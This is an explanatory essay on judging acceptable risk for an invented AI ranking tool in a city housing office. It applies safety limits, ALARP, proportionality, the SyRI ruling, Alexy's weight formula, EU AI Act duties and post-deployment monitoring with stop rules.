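Safety regulators face the same question about factories, railways and nuclear plants, and some set numerical limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers. For members of the public, who usually haven't chosen the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, an organisation may run the risk only if it has reduced it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

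A British court defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a case about a miner called Edwards who died when an unsupported section of tunnel collapsed. The court held that an employer must take a precaution unless the sacrifice it requires is *grossly* disproportionate to the risk. An employer must therefore take a precaution even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit. For risks to the public from nuclear plants, the HSE's inspectors have used as a starting point a cost of twice the benefit where the risk is low and ten times the benefit where it is high, so a plant may have to spend £10 million on a benefit worth £1 million where the risk is high.

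The HSE's limits are for deaths, and most late placements don't lead to one. Suppose one in every 1,000 unnoticed waits ended in a death, for instance because a violent partner killed the applicant. The 20 waits a year would then lead to 0.02 deaths a year among 2,000 urgent households, or 1 in 100,000 per household. That is between the HSE's two limits for the public, so the office would have to show that it couldn't reasonably do more to reduce the risk. But the "one in 1,000" is a guess, and the office has no comparable limit for nights spent in a car.

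The city council could set its own limit. Suppose it had decided before the tests that the office may miss no more than 2% of urgent households, overall or in any large group of applicants. The tool would meet this limit overall, at 1%, but exceed it for non-native speakers, at 3.3%. Such a limit is easy to check and hard to dismiss after the results are known. But no fact about housing justifies choosing 2% over 3%, and an office that has reached 1.9% has no reason to keep improving.

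Under the ALARP test, however, the remaining risk isn't acceptable yet. If non-native speakers make up 12% of all applicants, as they do of urgent ones, the office gets about five applications from them per working day. Spending ten extra minutes on each would take a caseworker roughly 200 hours a year and might find several of the eight urgent non-native households that the office would otherwise overlook. That much work isn't grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

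### Comparing the tool with its alternatives

French railway engineers have long used a principle called GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new train system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The test is attractive because people can apply it without agreeing on what an ideal system would achieve. The housing tool's first version would have failed this test because it missed 90 urgent households, while caseworkers ranking by hand missed 80.

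The new version easily beats the existing practice. But that may only be because the existing practice is so bad, and the office could make almost any tool pass this comparison by neglecting the alternatives. The paper checklist is a fairer comparison, and the tool looks less impressive against it.

| Urgent households missed per year | Non-native speakers | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
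| Caseworkers alone | about 10, if misses are evenly spread | about 70 | 80 |
| Paper checklist | about 4, if misses are evenly spread | about 31 | 35 |
| Tool and caseworkers | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The office knows only the totals for the first two rows, so it has to assume how the misses divide between the groups. If they are evenly spread, the tool would miss 19 fewer households that speak German as a first language than the checklist would, but four more that don't. The tool would then be "overall at least as good" but worse for a group that already has a harder time with public offices. If caseworkers also overlook non-native speakers more often when they use the checklist, the tool may be better for both groups. The office should sort its test results by language before anyone votes.

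The totals are also uncertain. Even if caseworkers catch half of the tool's mistakes, the margin of error in its second test means that between 11 and 36 households a year could still go unnoticed. That is clearly better than 80, but the upper end is slightly worse than the checklist's 35, which has its own margin of error.

A cost-benefit test adds money to the comparison. If the tool cost €150,000 a year more than the checklist, the city would pay €10,000 for each of the 15 additional households it found. That might be worth paying to keep a family from living in a car. Buying the tool would still be a poor decision if the same money paid for two more caseworkers who found 25 additional households.

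Under the usual test in welfare economics, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. The benefit to the 19 rescued households can then outweigh the harm to the four abandoned ones even if those four receive nothing. An assessor who uses a cost-benefit calculation should therefore always publish who wins and who loses alongside the total.

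### Reasonableness

Early drafts of the AI Act would have set a stricter standard than any of these. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticised the Commission's proposal to make providers reduce risks "as far as possible", taking the state of the art into account. Taken literally, this would mean a provider could never stop reducing risks, since it could always spend more or withdraw the product. In practice it would probably stop at whatever its industry considers normal. In its summary of the paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls the state of the art a "pressure valve", because a company that has reached it can say it has done everything possible.

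Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred amendments from the European Parliament that introduced reasonableness. The idea comes largely from negligence law, where a court considers how likely and serious the harm was, how much a precaution would have cost, and how useful the activity was. A company would have to defend its trade-offs openly instead of hiding them behind a technical standard. The final Act adopted only part of this. In the wording at artificialintelligenceact.eu, "reasonably" limits which risks the provider must address but doesn't appear in the sentence on acceptability.

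A British case from the 1960s shows what reasonableness can add. Electricity board workmen digging a trench in a London pavement laid a long-handled hammer across the path to keep people away. This was enough for sighted people, but a blind man named Haley tripped over it and lost his hearing. The House of Lords held the board liable. About one Londoner in 500 was blind, so the board should have expected blind people to walk there, and it could easily have provided a proper barrier.

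The housing office's caseworkers are a bit like that hammer. As a safeguard, they work for most people but less well for a group the office knows about: non-native speakers, who make up 12% of urgent households, far more than one in 500. A court applying the same reasoning would give little weight to the tool's good average performance.

The objection to reasonableness is that it's vague. Two reasonable people can disagree about the housing tool, and a provider may not learn that its precautions were unreasonable until it loses in court. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that these are value judgements and want regulators and affected people to have a say in them. Otherwise, a company would decide for itself whether its precautions were reasonable.

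### When may someone interfere with a right?

The tests so far allow a large enough benefit, or a high enough cost, to outweigh a harm. Many legal scholars reject this when rights are at stake. Orwat and colleagues contrast the AI Act's risk-based approach, in which duties depend on the level of risk, with a rights-based one, in which rules apply whatever the level. For example, a duty to give reasons for a refusal still applies even if most refusals are correct.

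Mantelero thinks lawmakers chose "acceptable" risk to encourage investment and tolerated some side effects on individuals in return for future benefits. The Catalan model he helped develop is stricter, because a benefit may justify an impact on a right but can't lower the impact's grade. Yeung and Bygrave, who see rights as boundaries, are stricter still.

This doesn't mean that nobody may ever interfere with a right. Article 52 of the EU Charter permits it under conditions that courts apply roughly in this order:

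1. A law provides for the interference.
2. The interference leaves the *essence* of the right intact.
3. It serves a legitimate purpose and is *suitable*, meaning that it actually helps to achieve that purpose.
4. It is *necessary*, because no milder measure would work as well.
5. It isn't *excessive*, so the harm to the right is in proportion to what the measure achieves.

The last three conditions make up the proportionality test. The essence of a right is the part that no purpose can justify taking away. In 2015, in a case started by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life. It also held that a law which gives people no legal remedy violates the essence of their right to judicial protection. If the housing office let nobody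 challenge a rank, the time saved couldn't justify it.

The tool's higher error rate for non-native speakers may be discriminatory. The Charter lists language among the prohibited grounds of discrimination. EU equality law also forbids practices that look neutral but put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless there is an objective justification, which must pass much the same proportionality test.

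Finding urgent households sooner is plainly a legitimate purpose. Saving money isn't enough, since the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that budgetary reasons alone can't justify discrimination. The tests suggest that the tool is also suitable. The fourth step, necessity, is harder to satisfy. Using only the checklist may be less harsh on non-native speakers, but it finds fewer urgent households in total, so that alternative doesn't make the tool unnecessary. However, the office could use the tool for everyone and add the checklist for non-native speakers. That would probably find at least as many urgent households and treat the two groups more equally, so the tool on its own is hard to call necessary.

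The office could miss this in a cost-benefit calculation, because the tool produces a large net benefit even without the checklist. The necessity step requires the office to look for a way to get the same benefit with less harm. ALARP is similar, but it gives much more weight to the organisation's own expenses.

Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as a balancing exercise of this sort. The Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion on the employee is the same in both cases, so only the purpose can explain the difference.

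### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020 a court in The Hague applied the proportionality test to SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The law let authorities combine up to 17 categories of data about people, such as their work, debts, housing and benefits. A risk model then picked out people officials might want to investigate. Several civil rights organisations, a trade union federation and two writers had sued the state.

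The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and important purpose, and that the state could use new technology for it. But the state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew them, so the judges could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. They saw a danger that it did, because the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The state also didn't automatically tell people that the system had examined their data. The judges held that the law failed to strike the fair balance that the European Convention on Human Rights requires for interferences with private life, and declared it not binding. The state didn't appeal.

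Nobody in the case had shown how many innocent people SyRI had flagged. The state lost because the law had too few safeguards to make such an intrusion into private life verifiable, so a low error rate that only the government could see wouldn't have changed the outcome. The judges also weren't persuaded by the argument that a SyRI report had no legal consequences of its own, because they found that it still significantly affected a person's private life. A court would probably respond the same way to a housing office that calls its ranking "only a recommendation".

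The city is in a better position than the Dutch state if it publishes its test results and lets independent experts rerun cases. The court did not question the importance of the state's purpose, so council members won't answer an objection that nobody can check the tool by describing how much homeless families need help.

### Alexy's weight formula

The fifth step, whether an interference is excessive, is the least precise. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to make the reasoning behind it explicit with a formula:

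Weight = (I₁ × A₁ × C₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × C₂)

The top line is about the right and the bottom line is about the purpose. *I₁* is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and *I₂* is how serious it would be to leave the purpose unfulfilled. Both can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). *A*, the abstract weight, is how important the right or purpose is apart from this case. *C* is how certain the facts are, with a value of 1 if they are certain, 0.5 if plausible and 0.25 if merely not evidently false. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the purpose prevails if it is below 1.

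Take the privacy of a woman whose account of her partner's violence goes through the model. The intrusion is arguably moderate, so I₁ is 2, and it is certain to happen, so C₁ is 1. Finding urgent households in time is very important, so I₂ is 4. The evidence that the tool will do this comes from old files and planted errors, not from real use, so C₂ is only 0.5. If the abstract weights are equal, they cancel out:

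(2 × 1) / (4 × 0.5) = 1

The result is a stalemate because the evidence of the benefit is weak enough to cancel the purpose's advantage, even though the purpose is twice as weighty as the intrusion. If a trial with current applications raised C₂ to 1, the result would be 0.5 and the purpose would prevail. If the trial lowered C₂ to 0.25, the result would be 2 and the office would have to protect the applicant's privacy.

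Alexy thinks that in a stalemate the legislature may decide either way. A housing office can't claim the same freedom, because nobody elected it to settle such questions. It should either get better evidence or ask the council.

The formula has attracted a lot of criticism. One problem is that it multiplies grades, which is as questionable here as in a risk matrix. If the three levels were 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the same case would come to 2 / 1.5, or about 1.33, and the right would take precedence. Alexy defends the doubling by arguing that a right's resistance grows as the interference deepens. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the resistance doubles.

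The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to balancing altogether. He argued that if courts can weigh a right against any public goal, the right loses its special force and becomes one interest among many, and that there are no rational standards for the weighing. The formula also has no obvious place for the number of people affected. It gives the same result whether the tool rescues 15 families a year or 1,500, unless someone factors that number into I₂.

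The formula's defenders reply that the numbers only illustrate the structure of an argument, and that judges have to weigh things anyway. This seems right but incomplete. The housing office shouldn't report that its tool "scored 0.5", but filling in the formula makes people write down why they consider an intrusion moderate and how good their evidence is. In this example, it also shows that a better trial would settle more than another debate about privacy.

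### When values conflict

Some conflicts are between values, not between a right and a public purpose. A ten-minute call to every applicant would help the office respect their dignity, but the calls would take about as many hours as one full-time job. The office could use the same hours to read low-ranked files more carefully, which would protect people who might otherwise sleep in a car. If it can afford only one new caseworker, it has to choose between the calls and the more careful reading.

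The organisation should first check whether it really has to choose between the conflicting values, since many such conflicts arise only because there are too few staff or nobody has thought of another option. For example, a caseworker could call only the applicants who would otherwise wait, because they have the most to lose from a misunderstanding, and clear up doubts about their files on the same call.

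Equality can also conflict with everyone's welfare. The quickest way to equalise the tool's error rates would be to make it worse for native speakers. If the office missed 3.3% of both groups, it would miss about 67 urgent households a year instead of 20, without helping any non-native speakers. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. A sensible demand for equality doesn't require the office to miss more urgent households on purpose, but it does require the office to spend its next hour of work on the group that does worst.

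No general ranking settles the remaining conflicts, apart from the rule that nobody may trade away dignity or the essence of a right. The office has to decide each conflict and record what it gave up. The British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that a claim doesn't vanish when it is rightly overridden. A father who breaks a promise to take his daughter to the zoo because he has to take a neighbour to hospital does the right thing, but he still owes her an explanation and perhaps another trip. Similarly, the office owes an apology and help to any family it overlooked, even if launching the tool was the right decision.

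### Who may accept a risk that others bear?

A mountaineer can accept the risk of falling because she herself would fall. In the housing office, everyone who might sign the decision already has a home. The vendor gains a customer and the manager saves staff time, while the risk falls on people who had no part in the decision.

The draft standard, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, leaves the policy for setting the criteria to the provider's management, though a note describes consultation as useful for bringing in different views. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that the objection that standards bodies lack political legitimacy also applies to companies. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* adds that, legally, European standards are supposed to stay technical and leave political judgements to others. Most experts in an Ada Lovelace Institute study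 saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society.

The GDPR provides one outside check. An organisation must consult the supervisory authority before it starts processing the data if a data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. The authority can object, but its role isn't to decide how many families a city may overlook.

That leaves the elected city council, whose vote is the most obvious way to get the democratic legitimacy that Orwat and colleagues call for. Councillors can also find money for another caseworker, which the head of the housing office can't. But a majority vote does little to protect the people who carry most of this risk. In Germany, for instance, residents without EU citizenship can't vote in local elections, and they will include many of the non-native speakers whom the tool overlooks.

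The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a better test for imposed risks in 2003. He argued that everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk unless the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition, because the people drivers endanger also benefit from ambulances, buses and deliveries. Whether the housing tool meets it depends on what the applicant knows about herself. An applicant who didn't know which language she would grow up with should prefer the tool to the checklist, because it misses fewer households in total, but one who already knows that she writes poor German may have good reason to prefer the checklist.

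Applicants' consent does little to justify imposing the risk, because people with nowhere to sleep can't freely refuse. The approval of former applicants is better evidence that the risk is fair, but they can't consent on behalf of next year's applicants.

*Compensation* helps a family to pay for a hotel, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable in advance, particularly if the harm is an injury. It can even backfire. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when Israeli daycare centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, late pick-ups roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw the fine as the price of a service. A housing office with a compensation budget could likewise start to see compensation as the price of overlooking families.

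An *appeal* can reduce the harm itself, but only for families who use it and get an answer in time. It also gives applicants some power over the risk, as long as a successful appeal can lead to changes in the tool.

### A decision for the housing office

The tests give different answers about launching the tool in its present form.

| Test | Launch now? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 2%, overall and for each large group | No | The office would miss 3.3% of urgent non-native speakers |
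| As low as reasonably practicable | No | Extra reading of about five files a day would cost little |
| Comparison with caseworkers alone | Yes | 20 missed households instead of 80 |
| Comparison with the paper checklist | Probably | 20 instead of 35, but perhaps more non-native speakers |
| Cost and benefit | Depends on the price | 15 more households found than with the checklist |
| Reasonableness | No | The office knows which group its safeguard serves badly |
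| Proportionality | No | A milder procedure would probably work as well |

The four refusals have the same cause. Non-native speakers make up 12% of urgent households but 40% of those missed, and the office hasn't yet tried an obvious remedy. The office can try it without first deciding which theory of acceptable risk is correct. If the remedy works, most of the disagreement disappears. If it doesn't, the council will have to choose between finding more households overall and protecting non-native speakers better, but it will at least know how many families each option would help.

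The council's decision might read like this:

> The council expects about 20 urgent households a year to wait unnoticed if the housing office uses the ranking tool, though the number could be between 11 and 36. It permits the tool for six months, on four conditions, because the best alternative tested so far would miss about 35. First, when an applicant says that German is not her first language, a caseworker completes the paper checklist before seeing the model's rank, and the higher of the two ranks counts. Second, before launch, the office tests this procedure on several hundred more urgent files from non-native speakers. If the procedure misses a larger share of them than the checklist does, the office ranks non-native speakers' applications with the checklist alone. Third, for the first four weeks, caseworkers rank all applications with the checklist and the office acts only on their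 ranking. The office publishes a comparison with the tool's ranking before the tool affects anyone. Fourth, the office keeps emergency rooms free so that a household it has overlooked gets a safe place on the day the mistake is discovered. This permission covers mistakes in ranking, but not degrading treatment or unlawful discrimination, which the office must stop whenever it finds them. The head of the housing office can suspend the tool at any time, and the permission ends after six months unless the council renews it. The women's shelter advised the council not to launch the tool, and the council publishes the shelter's reasons with this decision.

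If the first condition moves more non-native speakers up the list, other people will move down, so the office has to check that native speakers with urgent cases don't wait longer as a result. The question about language should be optional, because some applicants will worry about why the city wants to know. Caseworkers can add any file whose German they find hard to follow.

The shelter may still be right. A checklist is cheap, anyone can understand it, and it doesn't require putting details of a woman's injuries through a model. Finding fifteen more urgent households a year is enough to make the tool worth trying, but the council should drop it if the four-week comparison shows that it finds only two or three more a year than the checklist.

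The office can start using the checklist tomorrow, whatever the council decides about the tool. Each month that caseworkers rank households without the checklist, they overlook about four urgent ones that they could have caught with it.

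## Checking the decision after deployment

In the invented example, the council permits the housing tool for only six months. The council based its decision on old files, caseworkers who knew a test was under way, and one version of a language model. All of these will change, so the estimate of 20 overlooked households a year becomes less reliable with every month of use.

### Why acceptance expires

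The applicants may change after deployment. If a large factory closes, people who have never asked the city for help will start to apply, and the model may misread their applications more often than those in the tests. Caseworkers change too. Before launch, they caught half of the tool's mistakes. If months of mostly correct rankings make them less careful and they catch only a quarter, the office will overlook 30 urgent households a year, even though the software hasn't changed.

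Other departments may also find new uses for the tool. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes a pilot in San José, California, in which companies trained image software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that homeless people might be living in. A department that wants to clear parked vans from the streets might also want to use the housing office's list of people who sleep in cars.

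The most abrupt change comes when the supplier replaces the language model. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under the same name. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, barely better than guessing. Models have improved a lot since then, but an update that makes a model better on average can still make it worse at a particular task.

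Some harms take longer to appear than any test lasts. For example, caseworkers might lose the habit of judging need for themselves within two years, but a two-week test would be too short to show this.

### Events that should reopen the assessment

The office can list in advance the events after which it will look again, and what it will do each time.

| Event | What the office does |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or updates the model | Runs the old and new versions on the same files and reads every file whose rank changes |
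| Someone changes the form, the definition of "urgent" or the model's instructions | Repeats the ranking test and the letter test |
| Different people start to apply | Tests recent files, group by group |
| Caseworkers get less time per file, or many of them are new | Plants errors again |
| Another department asks for the rankings | Refuses, or starts a new assessment for the new purpose |
| Someone dies or is badly hurt, or a court finds discrimination | Suspends the part of the tool involved and searches for similar cases |

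When the supplier changes the model, the office needs the supplier's cooperation to check the new version. The contract should require the supplier to give notice, say 30 days ahead, and to keep the old model available until the office has finished comparing the two. The office should compare which households each version misranks as well as how many, because both might misrank 10 of 500 urgent households, but the new version's 10 could all be women fleeing violence.

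Canada similarly requires federal departments to review and update their published assessments on a schedule, and also when a system's functions or scope of use change, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Scheduled reviews catch gradual changes that wouldn't prompt a review on their own, such as caseworkers reading less over time.

The office also has to keep track of why it chose its limits. *Trustworthy AI Operations*, a white paper from Fraunhofer IAIS (Fink, Helmer et al., 2026), lists "decision records" and a catalogue of metrics among the documents for managing an AI system throughout its life. If the manager who set a limit leaves, her successor can use the decision records to check whether the reason for it still holds.

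### What to monitor for each value

| Value | What the office monitors | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Complaints about treatment, contemptuous phrases in a sample of drafted reasons, and how often caseworkers open the applicant's own account | People who expect bad treatment may not complain |
| Autonomy | How many applicants refuse the model, if the city offers that choice, and how long they wait | People may have missed the question |
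| Responsibility | How often caseworkers overrule the model, and how many corrections come before the household's deadline | Caseworkers may overrule it for bad reasons |
| Transparency | How many applicants appeal, how many win, and how many can say what the office believes about them | Perhaps only confident people appeal |

Suppose that 30 of 10,000 ranked applicants appeal in a year and 20 of them win. Two-thirds of the challenged ranks were wrong, and some applicants who didn't appeal probably had good grounds too. Reporting that only 20 of the 10,000 ranks were wrong would therefore probably understate the errors, which is another reason to search for similar mistakes after every successful appeal.

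The office should break down every figure in the table by group, though small numbers limit what it can learn. Before the council added its conditions, the office expected to overlook about eight urgent non-native speakers a year, or two per quarter. Four in one quarter would be double that but could easily be chance. If the office also counts the mistakes that caseworkers caught, it will have about twice as many cases to compare.

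Monitoring must include people the tool did not select. If caseworkers reread only the files the model ranked high, they will find less urgent households that were ranked too high but miss urgent ones near the bottom of the list. The regular random sample of the whole list solves this. *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), discusses random samples for systems of this kind.

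### Why few complaints prove little

People can't complain about a mistake they don't know about. In the Netherlands, the authorities registered some convictions under the wrong person's name. They know of 867 cases, and there may be more. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* (2026), a report by the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), points out that some people don't know they may wrongly have a criminal record and so can't report it. The Court wants the government to tell people when it creates or changes their record.

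People may also not know that AI was involved in a decision about them. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software and to tell applicants that they use it. It was the first law of its kind in the world, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Legal Reader reports that researchers at Cornell University checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The city enforces the law in response to complaints, and had received none at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. An applicant who has never seen a notice is unlikely to complain that software rejected her. The missing audits aren't necessarily violations, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions, and some employers say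 theirs doesn't.

A lack of known harm doesn't show that an AI system is safe. When the Dutch parliament asked whether AI had ever led directly to unacceptable harm, the government answered that it knew of no such case. But public bodies had told the Court of Audit that, for 35% of the AI systems they were using, they didn't know whether the system met expectations.

Each quarter, the housing office could phone 50 randomly chosen applicants and ask whether they know that a computer program suggested their rank, and whether they know how to have a mistake corrected. If only ten know about the program, the office shouldn't treat a low number of complaints as evidence that the program is working well.

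### A stop rule for the housing tool

The limit for overlooked households, like the limits for the tests, should be set in advance so that nobody can explain away a bad quarter.

The office expects to overlook about 20 urgent households a year, or five a quarter, but finding seven in one quarter isn't cause for alarm. Someone who rolls a fair die 30 times can expect five sixes but will often get three or eight. Similarly, about 500 urgent households apply each quarter and each has roughly a 1% chance of being overlooked, so the count depends partly on who happens to apply. If the mistakes are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and about 96% of quarters will have between one and nine overlooked households.

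A sensible rule has two limits. The office reopens the assessment if the model overlooks 10 households in a quarter. If it overlooks 15, the office also suspends the model's ranking and uses the paper checklist until the review is finished. The table shows how often each limit would be reached in a single quarter.

| Households really overlooked per year | Average per quarter | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 15 or more |
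|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the estimate for the tool) | 5 | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 35 (the estimate for the checklist) | 8.75 | 38% | 3% |
| 40 (twice the estimate for the tool) | 10 | 54% | 8% |
| 80 (the estimate for caseworkers alone) | 20 | Over 99% | 90% |

If the tool works as expected, the lower limit of ten causes a false alarm about once every eight years. A limit of eight would catch a doubling in 78% of quarters instead of 54%, but would cause a false alarm about once every two years. The lower number might still be worth choosing, since a review takes only a few days of work and each overlooked household may spend nights in a car. But staff stop taking alarms seriously when most of them are false, which is a reason to keep the limit at ten.

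Reaching the upper limit of 15 in one quarter would be strong evidence that the tool is no better than the checklist, so the office should then stop using it. But if the tool became only slightly worse than the checklist, it would probably take years for a quarter to reach that limit. The council should therefore also compare the running total with the checklist whenever it decides on renewal.

These figures all hold only if the office finds every household it has overlooked. If it finds only half, it will count about 2.5 per quarter and almost never reach ten, even if the tool is working as badly as the council feared. To find more overlooked households, the office could message the safe number on the form a few days after telling a household to wait, and ask whether the family has somewhere to sleep. If that is impossible, experienced staff could reread a random 25% of the low-ranked files.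 They would expect to find one or two overlooked households, and four should trigger the review. This check is much less sensitive and would reveal a doubling in only 24% of quarters.

A very low count also deserves attention. If the true number is 20 a year, the chance of a quarter with none is less than 1%. A report of zero may mean that the tool has improved or that nobody has looked.

A single case of the gravest harms should reopen the assessment, whatever the counts are. If a violent partner injures a woman while she waits, the office should reopen it that day, even if she is the only overlooked applicant that quarter. The office also has to be able to work without the tool, so once a month caseworkers could rank all the day's files with the checklist to stay in practice.

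### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act contains no such numbers. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a deployer must update its impact assessment only if it "considers" that something in the assessment has changed or is out of date. A city that never checks can therefore truthfully say that it hasn't noticed a change. Updating the assessment also doesn't require the city to decide again whether to use the system.

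The provider's main duty after the sale, under Article 72, is to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. Much of this data will have to come from deployers. The vendor of the housing tool, for example, can't see which families slept in a car, so the contract should specify which figures the city will send and how quickly the vendor has to respond.

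Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning about them, or 10 if someone has died. A deployer that discovers one must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by the tool against non-native speakers probably counts. A family spending a cold night in a car may not, so the office could overlook many families without anyone having to report it.

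Like the other high-risk duties, these will have little effect before December 2027. Even then, a deployer will have to work out for itself when a risk obliges it to suspend the system. *The Law of Stop* (2026) surveyed 40 legal instruments and found only seven with a provision on halting an AI system.

### What organisations do in practice

The best overview of government practice is *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), for which the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 public organisations about their AI. They listed 433 systems, of which 287 were in use or under trial.

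| Did the organisation assess the risks? | Systems in use or under trial |
|---|---|
| Yes | 132 (46%) |
| No | 81 (28%) |
| It didn't know | 74 (26%) |

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that a third of the systems that organisations themselves considered high-risk had no risk assessment. Most of the existing assessments were about privacy, and some were only quick scans. Three organisations put systems for comparing fingerprints into three different risk classes, although they may have used them for different purposes. The report warns that organisations have an incentive to choose a low class. The situation may be worse than reported, because the auditors relied on what the organisations told them and didn't check the quality of any assessment.

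Organisations can't reassess systems they don't know they have. One Dutch organisation told the auditors that AI could arrive unnoticed as part of ordinary software. In 2026, New York's state comptroller found that New York City had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations and still had no complete inventory of its AI tools (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026).

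Canada publishes more than most countries. World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 published assessments, nearly half of which concerned the immigration department. Officials it interviewed suggested that assessments improve when lawyers and specialists in the field work on them with computer scientists. The Canadian government has since released a register of its AI, which *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed. The register lists 409 systems, but 86% of them serve internal purposes and many wouldn't need an assessment under the Canadian rules.

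Das and colleagues found that the register's entries describe the technology but leave out much about the staff who use it, including how they use their discretion, what training they get and how they deal with uncertainty. They warn of "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see that a system exists but can't challenge it. They studied only the register, so some departments may be handling these matters well without writing about them there.

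### Are assessments just box-ticking?

Much of this evidence supports the critics. An organisation that chooses its own risk class, fills in a privacy form and never looks at the results has protected nobody. Accountability tasks are also a burden, and one Dutch organisation complained that its developers spent so much time on them that the effect could be paralysing.

An organisation can also control risks well without good documentation. In 2026 the Algemene Rekenkamer examined iTrechter, a police system that scans passing vehicles and picks out possibly suspicious ones. The police had never carried out the legally required data protection assessment, yet most of the 48 risks the auditors checked were wholly or partly under control. A public prosecutor judges each search profile before the police use it, the team discusses the profiles often and corrects mistakes quickly, and no profile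 may run for longer than a year. The missing assessment still mattered because the police procedure didn't cover indirect discrimination, a risk the police should have identified in a proper assessment.

Other assessments did lead to changes. The Spanish university team removed the students' dashboards from its platform after discussing how a prediction of failure would affect them. Amsterdam prepared its assessment documents for Smart Check first, but abandoned the system only after a pilot with real applications produced bad results. In the 2024 Dutch survey, organisations' reasons for ending systems included negative advice from their lawyers and models that predicted too poorly. The rules for assessments can also improve. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* criticised the rules for not requiring departments to release their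 peer reviews. Under the guide by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025), departments must publish a review or a summary before a system at Level II or above starts operating.

A duty to assess can change behaviour even when nobody enforces it. According to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some New York employers avoided hiring software altogether because of the audit law. Whether applicants are better off depends on how fairly those employers choose without the software.

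None of this shows how often assessments work. Published assessments mostly concern systems that went ahead, so a review of them will miss projects that an assessment stopped early. But many projects would have ended without an assessment. *To Build or Not to Build* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them, cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 30% of generative AI projects would end after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. To estimate how many projects end because of an assessment, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without one, and there seems to be no good study of that kind.

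The charge of box-ticking is therefore fair for many assessments but not for the practice as a whole. The assessments in Amsterdam and in the Dutch police mattered because somebody looked at actual cases and had the power to say no. The housing office can collect evidence on whether its own reviews change what it does. Before each review, the head of the office writes down what she would do with the tool if there were no review, and afterwards she records what she did. If the two are the same every time for several years, the council should ask whether caseworkers could use the hours spent on reviews to read files instead.
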